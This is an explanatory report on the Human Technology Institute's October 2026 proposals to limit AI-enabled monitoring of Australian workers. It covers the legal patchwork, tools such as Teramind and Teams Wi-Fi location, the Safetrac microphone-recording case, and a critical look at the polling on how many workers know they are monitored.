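# The October 2026 report on hidden AI monitoring of Australian workers

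## What the October 2026 report said

*Drawing the Line* is about how Australian employers use technology to observe, record and assess their workers, and how the law should limit this. The Human Technology Institute (HTI), a research and policy institute at the University of Technology Sydney, published the report on 20 October 2026. HTI's main claim is that new tools, many of them built on artificial intelligence, have spread monitoring through Australian workplaces while the law gives workers little protection from excessive monitoring. Its main proposal is a new rule in federal employment law requiring monitoring to be "fair and reasonable".

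In the same week, HTI's co-director, Edward Santow, a former Australian Human Rights Commissioner, told a public hearing of the federal parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence that AI was "supercharging an extraordinary rise in the surveillance of workers", according to Information Age's *AI 'supercharging' surveillance of Australian workers* (2026). He added that workers in all sectors too often faced almost constant surveillance on their work-issued or personal devices. The committee's remit was much wider than the workplace, and it had already heard from executives of US AI companies. At its hearing on 21 October, the deputy chair quarrelled with the AI researcher Toby Walsh, who had written that members should have asked the executives harder questions, as Brookes (2026) reported in *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing*. The committee's report was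 due by 30 November.

### The Australian setting

Both federal and state or territory laws govern the monitoring of Australian workers. The federal Fair Work Act 2009 covers pay, dismissal and bargaining for most employees, and the federal Privacy Act 1988 covers how federal agencies and larger private organisations handle personal information. The states and territories have their own laws on surveillance devices and safety at work. New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory, the small territory around Canberra, also have laws specifically on workplace surveillance. An employer with offices in Sydney and Brisbane must therefore follow the federal Acts and two different sets of state rules. Seven months before the October report, *Surveillance Creep*, by HTI staff (Farthing, Sacher and colleagues, 2026), had described this as a burden on businesses and a source of unequal protection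 for workers.

The Fair Work Commission is the federal tribunal that hears unfair dismissal claims and workplace disputes and sets minimum conditions. The Fair Work Act sets minimum conditions for every employee it covers. A modern award adds binding minimum pay and conditions for an industry or occupation, such as retail or nursing. An employer and its staff, usually through a union, may also negotiate an enterprise agreement, which replaces the award at that employer once the Commission approves it. An individual contract can offer more than these minimums but not less. HTI's proposals use the Act, the awards and the agreements.

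All of this is mainly for employees, meaning people who work under a contract of employment. Independent contractors sell their services to a client as businesses, at least on paper, and gig workers take single jobs, such as a ride or a delivery, through an online platform. Most of the Fair Work Act's protections do not cover contractors or gig workers. However, platform workers and owner-drivers now have access to the Commission, according to the Centre for Future Work's *Landmark workplace law reforms are working, but unfinished, new research finds*, and can contest an unfair "deactivation", in which a platform shuts a worker out of its app. In March HTI used the word "worker" for employees, contractors and gig workers. Whether a new rule in the Fair Work Act would protect all three groups depends on whom parliament includes.

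### From the March snapshot to the October report

HTI had been asking for limits on monitoring for some time. In 2024 it published *Invisible Bystanders*, a study of how Australian workers experience AI and automation. The remedies UTS listed from that study included law reform to clarify how and why AI systems may monitor workers.

*Surveillance Creep*, by Sophie Farthing, Sarah Sacher, Edward Santow and Angus Vos, followed in March 2026. HTI called it a snapshot report, and it was the first stage of a project whose stated aim was a law-reform proposal. The report surveyed the tools on the Australian market, the harms that workers and unions had reported, and the gaps between the various statutes. It accepted that employers have good reasons to monitor, such as safety and checking that people do their jobs. It used international human rights law to separate reasonable from unreasonable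 monitoring, based on the employer's purpose, the effect on workers' rights, and whether the purpose justifies that effect.

Much of the report's criticism concerned consent. Employers commonly treat a contract clause or general policy as proof that staff have agreed to monitoring. Sacher, a policy specialist at HTI, objected in UTS's announcement of the report that such contracts are often vague, and that nobody consents freely "when a person's job is hanging in the balance".

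In their March paper, Farthing and colleagues offered only a "preliminary view" on reform. The federal government had already committed to adding a fair and reasonable test to the Privacy Act, which would bind organisations whether or not individuals had agreed to the use of their information. Farthing and colleagues suggested spelling out what the test would mean for workplace monitoring, ideally as a single national standard. They then asked unions, industry, civil society and governments whether the test's criteria were a suitable basis for judging monitoring, and whether the law should adapt them to the workplace.

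By October, HTI had turned its preliminary view into a set of recommendations. It now wanted the test in the Fair Work Act, with the Fair Work Commission hearing complaints. This would move the issue from general privacy law to a system that workers and unions already use. *Australian Institute Urges Legal Fairness Test for Workplace Surveillance* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the federal privacy regulator's position that the Privacy Act does not specifically address workplace surveillance. Using the Fair Work Act would also avoid the Privacy Act's exemption for private employers, which covers many uses of staff records. A test that sat only in the Privacy Act would not apply to those uses unless parliament also narrowed the exemption.

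HTI's opinion of the existing law had hardly changed since March, when it described a "complex, confusing and gap-ridden patchwork". In October it called the laws "complicated, confusing and riddled with gaps".

### Findings and recommendations

Information Age, which quoted the October report at some length, gave these as HTI's findings:

- Employers now have a growing range of monitoring tools, including keystroke tracking, screen capture, message monitoring, AI-enabled webcams, fingerprint scans and wearable devices that read signals from the nervous system.
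- Employers are introducing the tools across "the full range of Australian workplaces".
- Most workers do not know the full extent of the monitoring.
- Monitoring can blur the boundary between work and home, damage workers' dignity and wellbeing, and raise the risk of bias and discrimination.
- Australia's laws on the subject are confusing and incomplete.

EconoTimes reported several more:

- Cheaper technology and remote work have helped monitoring to spread.
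- Employers monitor for safety, cybersecurity, productivity and the protection of property.
- The resulting data can affect a worker's hours, pay and discipline.
- Unreasonable monitoring can erode trust as well as privacy and health.

Between them the two outlets also set out what HTI wanted done:

- Parliament should amend the Fair Work Act to require that monitoring be fair and reasonable.
- Workers should be able to bring complaints about monitoring to the Fair Work Commission through a dedicated channel.
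- Modern awards and enterprise agreements should add more detailed rules for particular workplaces.
- Regulators should provide guidance.
- A minister should have the power to prohibit monitoring products that pose an unacceptable risk to workers' rights, after public consultation and advice from regulators.
- The federal government should simplify the law and lead the effort to make protections consistent across the country.

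*Australian employers using AI to track workers without their knowledge, report warns* (2026), an article in The News International that relayed a Guardian story, mentioned rules that would make employers justify monitoring and consult their staff about it.

Most of the package concerns how an individual employer uses a tool, so the same camera might pass the test at a warehouse gate and fail it in a changing room. The ministerial power would instead take a product out of use everywhere, whatever an employer's reason for wanting it. HTI pointed out that a House of Representatives committee had already recommended a complaints channel. It also argued that the government had a mandate to act because it had put workers at the centre of its National AI Plan of December 2025.

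### What kind of evidence it rests on

*Drawing the Line* is a law-reform report. HTI used polling, evidence from unions, published research and reported cases to argue for changing the statutes. It did not inspect employers' systems, or sample workplaces to find out how many monitor their staff and what tools they use, so some of its claims are better supported than others.

The legal claims are the easiest to check, since anyone can compare them with the Acts. The polling comes from a March 2026 survey of more than 2,000 Australians by Talbot Mills for the Minderoo Foundation, a philanthropic body. The survey is good evidence of what people know and think about monitoring, but only indirect evidence of what employers do.

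The unions gave specific accounts of harm. The Australian Workers Union described a distribution warehouse where a productivity tool had affected workers so badly that some reportedly had panic attacks before going in. The Victorian Trades Hall Council, the umbrella body for Victorian unions, described a young woman whose employer made her stay on a Zoom call for the whole working day, and who quit without another job to go to. These accounts show that monitoring can do serious harm, but not how often it does, because unions hear from members with grievances and choose which accounts to put forward. The submission that the Victorian Trades Hall Council (2024) made to a state inquiry, which HTI drew on in March, has the same limitation. It quotes members identified by an initial and an occupation, among them hospitality workers, a retail worker and a secondary school educator.

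Some of the reported cases reached the public through several intermediaries. The News International repeated two examples from The Guardian. In one, a fast-food chain allegedly put cameras in changing rooms to stop staff using their phones. In the other, a supermarket cashier received a final written warning after an AI system detected a very low rate of scanning errors. EconoTimes reported that in a July speech the federal employment minister, Amanda Rishworth, told a similar story about a retail worker with 20 years' service and credited it to the shop workers' union. None of these accounts includes an employer's side.

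Santow's claim of an "extraordinary rise" is harder to support than the individual harms, because showing a rise requires comparable figures from at least two dates. In March Farthing and colleagues wrote that monitoring had risen dramatically, but they also called the subject "understudied in Australia" and warned that the available data came from different audiences, sample sizes and years. Their two surveys of Australian employers dated from 2020 and 2021, and neither tracked the same employers over time. Monitoring has probably still grown, since the software has become cheaper and many people now work from home, but the size of the increase is unknown.

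### "Without their knowledge" and the awareness gap

The News International reported in its headline that employers were tracking workers "without their knowledge". Information Age quoted HTI's narrower wording, that most workers "simply don't know the true extent of surveillance they are subjected to". HTI called this an "awareness gap" and said it was "quickly closing".

Workers can fall into that gap even if they know about some of the monitoring. An office worker may know about the lobby camera and the log of building passes, but not that software also counts keystrokes. A worker's ignorance also doesn't prove that the employer kept the monitoring secret. The employer may have said nothing, which is covert monitoring in the ordinary sense, or may have disclosed the software in a policy that the worker signed years ago and never understood. The headline suggests the first case, but HTI's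 phrase covers both. The second may well be common, since employers so often rely on general clauses in contracts.

Some cases are plainly covert. The March snapshot includes a press report that Safetrac, a compliance training company in Victoria, had used software on home workers' laptops to record sound through their microphones without their knowledge. HTI's evidence does not show how many such cases there are. The poll found that only 9 per cent of respondents knew of monitoring at their own workplace, but it did not establish how many of the others had an employer that monitored them. A single poll also cannot show that the gap is closing.

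The Australian HR Institute's *6 common questions about employee monitoring* combined two figures into a stronger claim, that 91 per cent of surveyed employers used monitoring software while only 9 per cent of "their workforces" knew of it. Both numbers are in the March snapshot, but they come from separate surveys. The 91 per cent figure is from 2021 and describes employers who tracked the location of remote workers. The 9 per cent figure is from the 2026 poll of the general public, whose respondents were not those employers' staff.

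The charge of hidden monitoring was already familiar by October 2026. A Victorian parliamentary inquiry had reported in May 2025 that employers were monitoring staff "frequently without workers' knowledge or consent", as Tham, Blackham and Goldenfein (2025) put it in *Being monitored at work?*. They also observed that workers who know about monitoring can do little about it.

That second complaint is at least as prominent as the first in HTI's examples. The warehouse staff knew that a system timed their toilet breaks, and the young woman on Zoom left because she knew her employer was watching. More disclosure would not have helped any of them. HTI's proposed test would cover secret monitoring and also monitoring that a worker knew about and had agreed to in writing.

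## How employers collect data on workers

Employers collect most of their data on workers through equipment that the job needs anyway, such as laptops, phones, door passes and security cameras. In 2025 the Victorian inquiry found optical, listening, data, tracking and physical surveillance in workplaces, according to a summary by Tham and colleagues. Employers have had cameras, call recordings and computer logs for decades, but somebody had to watch, listen to or read them, and managers rarely had time to check more than a sample. AI software can check all of this material and send a manager only the parts that match a rule or look unusual.

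Employers seem to use familiar devices most. Stakeholders told the GAO, the US federal government's auditor, that cameras, microphones and computer monitoring software were among the most used tools. In a 2024 survey of Victorian members of the National Tertiary Education Union, which Farthing and colleagues cited in March, the most common methods were visual recording and the monitoring of computers, email and work metrics. HTI also lists retinal scans and nervous-system wearables, but these were not among the most common methods in the survey.

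### Software on a work computer

A monitoring program runs in the background on a computer and records what the user does. Some programs only count keystrokes and mouse movements, to show whether anyone is at the desk. Others record the text itself, which can include sentences the worker deleted before sending. Screen capture saves pictures of the display at intervals or shows it live. Web logs list the sites a worker opened and how long each stayed open. Email and chat monitoring can cover both contacts and message content.

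Teramind, a US company, sells software that does most of this, and several competitors offer similar tools in Australia. Big Brother Watch, a British not-for-profit that campaigns on privacy, investigated the software and found that it could track almost everything on a computer, down to "every click and keystroke". Supervisors can watch a worker's screen live or open a dashboard with detailed, real-time information on each worker. The software also sends "behaviour alerts", which, according to Farthing and colleagues, are triggered by events such as a visit to a job-listing website or an email that the software rates as "angry". Safetrac used Teramind to record its home workers.

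An alert for visits to job sites needs only a list of web addresses, and employers could have set one up twenty years ago. A simple search can also find every email containing the word "union". An alert for angry emails is different because the software has to infer a mood from the wording, and it may get this wrong. AI therefore extends monitoring from what workers did to what they may have felt or meant.

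Even a complete log leaves out a good deal of work. A lawyer who spends an hour reading a contract or talking to a client types almost nothing. The Finance Sector Union told a federal parliamentary committee that keystrokes are a "proxy" for productivity and do not give the whole picture, according to Parliament of Australia's *Data, privacy and surveillance*. The log can also capture much besides work, especially on a laptop at home, where the microphone or webcam may pick up a partner or a child. Some employers also monitor workers through personal devices.

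### Microsoft Teams and the office Wi-Fi

Employers can monitor workers without buying a dedicated monitoring product. Microsoft Teams, which many offices use for chat, calls and meetings, has optional usage analytics and takes in data from other Microsoft products. It can also update a worker's location when their laptop joins the office Wi-Fi. The News International reported that HTI's researchers singled out this feature in October.

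Microsoft (2025) put the feature on its public product roadmap in April 2025. The company launched it only in June 2026, after several delays and a backlash, according to Okemwa (2026), in *Microsoft restores Teams’ Wi‑Fi tracking after backlash and adds new controls*. In Microsoft's *Configure automatic update of work location*, a guide for administrators, the company describes a process that runs roughly as follows:

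1. The employer's administrators register the company's wireless networks. If they also match the individual access points, the devices that broadcast the Wi-Fi signal, to particular buildings, Teams can show which building a worker is in. Otherwise it shows only that the worker is in the office.
2. An administrator switches the feature on, either for all staff or for chosen groups. It is off until then, and workers cannot turn it on by themselves.
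3. The administrator chooses between two settings. In "Ask" mode, a banner in Teams invites workers to opt in, and Teams shares nothing until they do. In "Inform" mode, the banner tells them that the feature is active and offers a way to opt out. Colleagues can see the location of anyone who does not.
4. The worker must also allow Teams to use the location service in Windows or macOS.
5. When the laptop joins a registered network, changes networks or wakes from sleep, Teams updates the location. It does not check continuously in between.
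6. Teams clears the location at the end of the worker's set hours and ignores connections outside them.

Tobias Asböck, a systems engineer, tried the feature and described the result in Topedia's *Configure work location auto-detection via WLAN in Microsoft Places and Teams* (2026). Asböck had blocked Teams from using the Windows location service and had to lift the block before opting in through the app's privacy settings. Teams later displayed a message that it had updated the location from the Wi-Fi signal. In Asböck's tests, the silent update did not work on a computer with a network cable also plugged in.

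Microsoft maintains that the feature is "not a tracking tool and can't be used to monitor employee attendance". It keeps no history of locations and gives administrators no reports. Workers can also change their location manually at any time, even to show that they are in the office when they are at home. The feature's stated purpose is to help colleagues meet. Microsoft's launch announcement, *Workplace presence, made effortless* (McReynolds, 2026), gives the examples of arranging lunch, booking a desk near one's team and switching a meeting to in person.

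These limits make the feature a poor attendance register, but managers can still use it to check attendance. If a worker shares their location with colleagues, their manager can see it too and record it each morning. McReynolds explained that Teams shows workers as "Remote" when they are not on a registered network, so an absence on a compulsory office day would be easy to spot.

Workers' control over the feature also weakened during its development. In an earlier version of the guide, Microsoft stated that administrators could not consent on users' behalf. The later Inform mode lets an employer assume by default that staff agree, although workers must still give permission for the location service. Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s workplace check-in via Wi-Fi tracks who’s in the office* reported that privacy advocates and labour groups had objected to employers enabling the feature while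 workers control only their own use of it.

Some specialists think the concern is overblown. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Auto-Updating Teams Work Location is Not Employee Monitoring* (2025) argued that makers of real monitoring software would not see the feature as competition. The comparison is fair because a building name that disappears at the end of the day reveals far less than Teramind's record of a worker's screen. An employer that wants an attendance record can also get a better one from its door passes. However, the article appeared in October 2025, when Microsoft was still presenting the feature as opt-in.

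### Places, vehicles and cameras

When a worker uses an access card, the security system records the card number, the door and the time. A manager can ask for a list of one person's arrivals and departures. Desk sensors detect whether a seat is occupied, usually to help plan office space. If staff book desks by name, the employer can work out who was sitting there and for how long. Neither device needs AI, though software can compare months of entries and report a change in someone's habits.

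Employers use GPS to track people who work on the move. A unit in a company vehicle or an app on a phone reports its position, and a supervisor can follow it on a map or replay the route later. In gig work, the same app often assigns jobs and records the worker's location. Tracking can also protect people. In mines, for example, a system that locates each miner can warn of nearby hazards.

Location tracking can easily continue after work because workers usually take their phones home. In *Surveillance in Australian Workplaces* (2024), its submission to the Victorian inquiry, the United Workers Union said members had complained of monitoring "creeping into non-work areas of life". Lansing (2026) reports in *Are You Sure You’re Not Being Surveilled At Work?* that a coalition of research and labour organisations in the United States found that some systems keep collecting data outside working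 hours.

Headsets can give workers instructions and collect data on them. At the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths, warehouse workers wore headsets that gave them AI-generated instructions on which items to pick. The company also measured how fast each person worked, and the scores could lead to discipline. In 2026, Burger King announced an AI assistant named Patty for its headsets. According to KESQ's *Your boss is watching you* (2026), Patty tracks whether cashiers leave out "please" and "thank you", and alerts staff when a soda fountain is running low. Restaurant managers could already overhear rude cashiers, but they could not listen to every order on every shift. Similarly, call centre supervisors used to sample a few recorded calls, and software can now transcribe and analyse all of them.

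With traditional CCTV, guards had to watch a bank of screens, or somebody had to go back through the recording after a theft or an accident. Newer cameras and webcams can identify people and objects and follow their movements. Once software has labelled the footage, a manager can search it for one worker, or for everyone who was holding a phone, without watching hours of video. The law firm Lander & Rogers told employers in *Workplace surveillance and AI* that AI was changing how they monitor safety, productivity and security.

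Searchable footage also makes it easier for employers to reuse data for a new purpose, which is known as purpose creep. Farthing and colleagues gave the example of an employer who installs cameras to protect staff from abusive customers and then uses them to look for unsatisfactory behaviour by staff. This requires no new equipment, and workers who accepted the cameras for their safety may never learn of it.

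In the most intrusive camera case in coverage of the October report, a fast-food chain allegedly put cameras in its changing rooms. The News International did not name the chain or say when this happened, and nothing in its account suggests that the cameras used AI. If the allegation is true, the cameras were intrusive because of where the employer put them, whether or not they used AI.

### Fingerprints, faces and wearables

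Some employers use biometrics, meaning measurements of a person's body, to check identity at a door, a time clock or a computer. A fingerprint scanner typically turns the pattern of the finger into a string of numbers and compares it with one on file. If they match, the system opens the door or records the start of a shift. This prevents workers from clocking on for absent colleagues and can protect confidential records. But if fingerprint data is stolen, the worker can't replace the fingerprint as they could a stolen pass.

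Facial recognition requires less cooperation than a fingerprint scanner, which a worker has to touch, because a camera can recognise a face as the worker walks past. Lansing reported that the Californian coalition's list of biometric data also included eye movement, gait and voice. A device can record all of these while a person works.

Wearables collect data on workers' bodies throughout a shift. A smartwatch can collect health data, and headsets or chest straps can track heart rate and other physical signs of stress and fatigue. A supervisor may see the results as an alert about a tired driver or a wellbeing score on a dashboard. Vendors often sell such products as a benefit to staff. *Slippery Slope*, a paper on the University of Melbourne's website, described a growing number of AI tools for monitoring health, safety and wellbeing, some marketed as ways to reduce burnout and stress.

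A sensor can measure a pulse fairly directly, but software infers stress from it, and a fast pulse may only mean that the worker has just climbed the stairs. Judging a state of mind from a face also requires inference. Fujitsu, the Japanese technology company, has developed an AI model that purports to assess concentration from facial expressions. Emotion recognition similarly infers feelings from the face, voice, body signals or writing.

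### What the records reveal in combination

Nearly all of these records include a time and an identifier, such as a login, a card number or a phone, so software can combine them into a single timeline for each worker. In the past, the security desk might have held the door records, the IT department the web logs and the fleet manager the GPS data, and few people would have had a reason to combine them. Farthing and colleagues counted the continuous collection and pooling of data from many sources among the new risks of AI tools.

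A hypothetical claims assessor at an insurance company has a door pass, a work laptop, a work phone and a company smartwatch. At 8.55 the pass opens the front door. At 10.20 the web log records a few minutes on a specialist clinic's website. The assessor leaves the building at 12.05, and the phone then records an hour at the clinic's address. In the afternoon the watch records a fast pulse, and the assessor's keystrokes fall by half. At 4.30 the assessor opens the company's policy on extended leave.

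An employer could infer from these entries together, though not from any one alone, that the assessor has an illness or a pregnancy that they have not mentioned to anyone at work. The guess could be wrong, because the appointment might have been for a parent. Either way, the employer would have learned or assumed something about the assessor's health without asking a medical question.

Unions say that some employers already combine data in this way to judge performance. The Finance Sector Union said that employers in the sector track office swipes, keystrokes and mouse clicks, and that AI then determines "whether we're working hard enough". The union accounts do not show how common the practice is. Technology companies and employers also sometimes use monitoring data to train AI models, which is unrelated to supervising the worker.

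### Why monitoring has grown

In March, Farthing and colleagues attributed the growth in monitoring to cheaper tools, the shift to remote work and new AI capabilities. HTI cited the first two causes again in October. The new AI capabilities let employers monitor more people more closely, and extend monitoring to workers' homes, bodies and emotions.

They also cited an estimate that worldwide sales of worker monitoring software came to US$1.98 billion in 2024, with a forecast of US$6.11 billion for 2033, or growth of about 13 per cent a year. The figures support the claim that demand is rising, but they measure worldwide spending, not the number of workers whom Australian employers monitor. If prices fall, the number of monitored workers could grow faster than sales.

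The three causes do not apply equally across workplaces. Remote work helps explain why employers put screen capture on laptops, but not why they monitor warehouse pickers and fast-food staff, who cannot work from home. Cheaper devices and better software are likelier reasons for monitoring those workers. In offices, employers can also gain monitoring tools through an update to a program they already use, as happened with the Teams location feature. Farthing and colleagues warned that this kind of integration makes monitoring less transparent, since workers may not see a new device or program that would prompt them to ask about it.

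## How many workers know they are monitored

HTI's evidence that workers do not know how closely their employers watch them consists mainly of one national poll, several union surveys and a few individual cases. Measuring the awareness gap requires knowing what share of workers are monitored and what share know they are. The poll gives an estimate of awareness, but estimates of monitoring vary widely and mostly describe employers or union members rather than workers in general.

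### How monitoring goes unnoticed

The simplest way to hide monitoring is to install software on a work laptop without telling the worker. StandOut CV, a careers website, compared 32 monitoring products, including Teramind. Almost half could track staff without their knowledge, according to UNLEASH's *Study almost half of monitoring tools track employees without their knowledge*. Only 9 per cent, or about three of the 32, could record sound from a worker's device. These figures describe what the products can do, and an employer may buy one that can run invisibly but still tell staff about it.

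Workers can also miss a new feature in a program they already use, such as the Teams location update, even if a banner announces it. With purpose creep, they may know about a device but not about a new use for its data. For example, staff may know that a call centre records calls for training but not that software later scores the recordings for mood.

Finally, an employer may disclose monitoring only in the kind of general clause that HTI criticised. A worker who has signed one may not know which tools are running, or when. Farthing and colleagues added that an employer may announce a new policy and treat workers' silence as consent.

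### The Safetrac case

Managers at Safetrac used monitoring software that most of the staff did not know about, and the company's policy was vague. The Australian Financial Review broke the story in August 2025. Jibble, a software vendor, summarises the sequence of events in its blog post *Australian firm faces backlash over remote work surveillance*.

Safetrac's chief executive, Deborah Coram, had worried about the productivity of remote staff since late 2024. When employees signed their contracts, they acknowledged a four-sentence surveillance policy that allowed the company to record audio during work. The company said it told staff at a meeting on 6 February 2025 to expect "additional employee computer monitoring and surveillance". By April it had updated the policy to allow "continuous monitoring through hardware and software" and devices that might capture images and sound.

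In mid-April, Safetrac installed Teramind on the company laptops of selected employees. For about two months, the software recorded their screens and, by default, microphone audio for up to ten hours a day. It picked up anything said near the laptop, including Teams meetings. Branson writes in *Safetrac's employee surveillance is more than a mere privacy breach* that the recordings reportedly included employees complaining about the chief executive. Staff feared that the company had recorded their families and confidential discussions with clients.

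Most employees did not know that Teramind was on the laptops. Even some managers seem to have misunderstood the plan. Those at an April meeting about monitoring underperformers did not recall any mention of Teramind or audio, and had assumed the company would monitor keyboard or browser activity.

Once they found out about the monitoring, some employees shut their laptops in closets or went outside to make phone calls. One employee's children began whispering near the computer. Several employees reported anxiety and depression, and WorkCover, Victoria's workers' compensation scheme, granted one of them weekly payments.

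Safetrac said the employees had consented through their contracts and the policy, and that managing performance was a "legitimate business purpose". Several employees replied that they had never agreed to live microphones for ten hours a day. At the end of June, Coram rewrote the policy to name Teramind, explain what it did and allow monitoring only between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m.

After two employees discovered the recordings, Safetrac locked them out of its systems and later dismissed them. It said it dismissed one for underperformance and the other over a text message that it considered a risk to its reputation. Both filed dismissal claims and complained to the safety authorities and the federal privacy regulator.

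Coram acknowledged in legal documents that the company had made the recordings. Victorian police opened an investigation into possible breaches of state surveillance law after receiving a report on 23 July 2025. Farthing and colleagues retold the case in March 2026, relying on the August press report, and mentioned no finding by the police, a tribunal or a regulator.

The case also shows how hard it is to classify workers as aware or unaware of monitoring. If a pollster had asked Safetrac's staff in May 2025 whether their employer used technology to monitor them, those who remembered the February meeting could truthfully have answered yes without knowing that their microphones were on.

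### The Minderoo poll

In the Talbot Mills poll for the Minderoo Foundation, 43 per cent of respondents were aware that some employers use technology, including AI, to monitor workers, but only 9 per cent knew of it at their own workplace. HTI used both figures in March and October.

In March, HTI paraphrased the questions without giving their exact wording. The wording could make a large difference to the answers. People who hear "technology (including AI)" may think of spyware and forget the camera over the till. If the interviewer reads out a list that includes cameras, door passes and email logs, many more will probably say yes. The answers would also depend on whether people could choose "unsure".

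It is also unclear how many of the respondents had a job. EconoTimes dated the polling to March 2026, but Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) describes a very similar Talbot Mills online survey of 2,010 adults from 20 to 28 January. That survey used quotas and weighting to match the population by age, gender and region, and had a maximum sampling error of 2.2 percentage points. Talbot Mills Research's *Data Privacy, Data Centres and Copyright* (2026) lists the firm's rounds of research on AI, and none is from March. HTI's figures may therefore come from the January survey, although the Safe AI Campaign did not publish any questions on monitoring at work. Only 1,336 of the January respondents had paid work, so about a third had no current workplace to report on.

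The poll also covered which purposes of monitoring people would accept, and here Farthing and colleagues described the respondents as workers. Most accepted monitoring for protecting company property (69 per cent), health and safety (68 per cent) and training (65 per cent). Fewer accepted it for tracking productivity (44 per cent) or observing and managing behaviour (39 per cent).

When Talbot Mills asked about particular methods, 72 per cent were highly concerned about audio surveillance, 71 per cent about live viewing of screens, 71 per cent about location tracking and 70 per cent about emotion recognition. Automated timesheets worried the fewest, at 48 per cent. People's views on purposes and methods can conflict. For example, most respondents accept monitoring that protects company property, but a tracker in a delivery van does this by following the driver's location, which most of them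 dislike.

Respondents also had to choose between two general statements. Fifty-two per cent called technological monitoring a fundamental breach of trust and privacy, while 38 per cent said employers were within their rights to monitor performance.

Three quarters of respondents agreed that employers should monitor only where they communicate it clearly and it is strictly necessary for checking that people meet their job requirements. The statement combined notice with necessity, so the result does not show how many people would be content with notice alone. The technology industry's own research also found strong support for notice. In the Tech Council of Australia's *Future Ready 2025* (2025), 96 per cent of workers said it was essential for employers to give clear information on the use of personal data when introducing new technology.

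Talbot Mills explored the subject further in focus groups in June 2026. Participants were generally comfortable with AI as a tool for their work, but much less comfortable with monitoring. They thought consent was necessary but not enough, and many, like Sacher, doubted that workers can agree freely when their jobs are at stake. Participants broadly agreed that employers should never record audio in workers' homes or watch their screens constantly, even with formal consent. Focus groups are too small to show how common such opinions are, but the participants' objections help explain why a clearer policy might not have satisfied Safetrac's staff.

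### What the 9 per cent can and cannot show

The News International reported that "only nine percent of Australians knew monitoring was happening in their own workplace". Only some of the other 91 per cent are monitored by their employer without knowing it. The rest include people without a job, people whose employers do not monitor them, and people who suspect monitoring but are not sure.

The size of that last group depends on how common monitoring is. Let p be the share of respondents whose employers monitor them, and assume that the 9 per cent who reported monitoring were all correct. The share of all respondents who are monitored without knowing it is then p − 0.09. As a share of the monitored respondents alone, it is:

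(p − 0.09) / p

If p is 0.30, for example, employers monitor 300 of every 1,000 respondents. Of these, 90 know they are monitored and 210, or 70 per cent, do not. The table gives the result for other values of p.

| Respondents with an employer that monitors them (p) | Unaware, per 1,000 respondents | Unaware, as a share of the monitored |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0 | 0% |
| 18% | 90 | 50% |
| 30% | 210 | 70% |
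| 59% | 500 | 85% |
| 91% | 820 | 90% |

The value of p is unknown. The 30 per cent figure is an illustration, and the 59 and 91 per cent figures come from surveys of employers, which do not measure the share of workers who are monitored. But if p exceeds 18 per cent, most monitored respondents are unaware of it, and that threshold is low if monitoring includes cameras, door passes and web logs. On these figures, HTI's claim about "most workers" is plausible, at least for workers whose employers monitor them.

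The result changes if many respondents had no job. Nine per cent of 2,010 adults is about 181 people. If all of them were among the 1,336 in paid work, 13.5 per cent of workers knew of monitoring at their workplace. The unaware share of monitored workers would then be 55 per cent if employers monitor 30 per cent of workers, and 77 per cent if they monitor 59 per cent. This correction applies only if HTI's figures come from the January survey and Talbot Mills put the question to everyone. If some respondents wrongly believed that their employer monitored them, awareness was lower than the survey suggests and the unaware share would be larger.

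Another poll casts more doubt on the 9 per cent figure. The polling company RedBridge surveyed 1,507 workers in New South Wales in mid-January 2026, according to Unions NSW's *Surging worker anxiety about artificial intelligence* (2026). HCAMag's *‘Threat has already arrived’* reported that 29 per cent of them said AI or automated systems had led to monitoring that felt intrusive. This is about three times the Minderoo figure, even though it leaves out monitoring that workers knew about and did not mind.

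Differences between the two polls might account for the whole discrepancy. RedBridge surveyed only workers, in a state with its own workplace surveillance law, and Unions NSW used the results to campaign for tougher rules. Asking about monitoring that feels intrusive may also bring more cases to mind than asking what people know about their workplace. Any estimate of the gap therefore depends heavily on the question. If 29 per cent of workers knew of monitoring and employers monitored 59 per cent, about half of the monitored workers would be unaware, rather than 85 per cent. If employers monitored only 30 per cent, hardly any would be unaware.

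### What employers and unions have reported

The two employer surveys that Farthing and colleagues cited date from the pandemic, when many employers had recently sent their office staff home. In 2020 Capterra, a website that compares business software, surveyed 1,400 Australian professionals, and 59 per cent of the business leaders among them used software to monitor their employees. A year later, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer surveyed employers and found that 91 per cent were using software to track their remote workers' locations.

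Both firms had a commercial interest in the subject, since Capterra lists monitoring products and the law firm advises employers. This may have affected who took part, but it does not make the answers false. The two surveys also asked about different things, so the higher figure in 2021 does not show that monitoring had increased.

A survey of employers also cannot show what share of workers they monitor. If nine firms with ten staff each use monitoring software and a tenth firm with 900 staff does not, 90 per cent of the firms monitor, but only about 9 per cent of the workers have an employer that does. If large employers monitor more than small ones, the share of firms could instead understate the share of workers. Even within one company, the software may cover only a few people, as it did at Safetrac.

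The law firm returned to the subject in 2024 with a survey on automation and AI. A March 2025 news item, *Almost Half of All Australian Workplaces Admit to Using AI*, put the share of workplaces using AI to monitor employees at "almost half" in its headline and "more than half" in its opening sentence. The survey suggests that the practice was common among the employers who answered, but the reported figure is too imprecise to show how common it is nationally.

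Unions have approached the question from the workers' side. Their recent surveys produced much higher figures for awareness than the Minderoo poll:

- The National Tertiary Education Union surveyed Victorian members in 2024. Of the 455 who responded, 53 per cent reported monitoring at work.
- In a Victorian Trades Hall Council survey the same year, 61 per cent of respondents were aware of surveillance in their workplace. Some 81 per cent said nobody had discussed it with them, and 1 per cent had been able to opt out.
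- The Finance Sector Union surveyed more than 1,000 finance workers in 2025, and half of them described the level of monitoring as high or very high. More than half said it had a negative effect on them and their work.

OHS Reps' *Report* on the Victorian parliamentary inquiry put the share lower, at 37 per cent, for members of the Community and Public Sector Union.

Union members who dislike monitoring are more likely to fill in a survey about it, which probably inflates these figures. Many of the respondents also worked in universities, finance or the public service, where people do much of their work on computers. But workers can only report the monitoring they know about, so the surveys will miss hidden monitoring. These biases push the figures in opposite directions, and nobody can tell from the results which is larger.

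The Trades Hall results also suggest that many workers learn about monitoring without a proper explanation from their employer. They may notice a camera, hear about the software from a colleague or find out when a manager quotes their own data at them. Surveys count these workers as aware, though they may know little about what the employer collects or why. A commentary on the Victorian inquiry, published by the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, described secret surveillance "in some workplaces", without notice or consultation. The surveys support that wording better than a claim about most workplaces.

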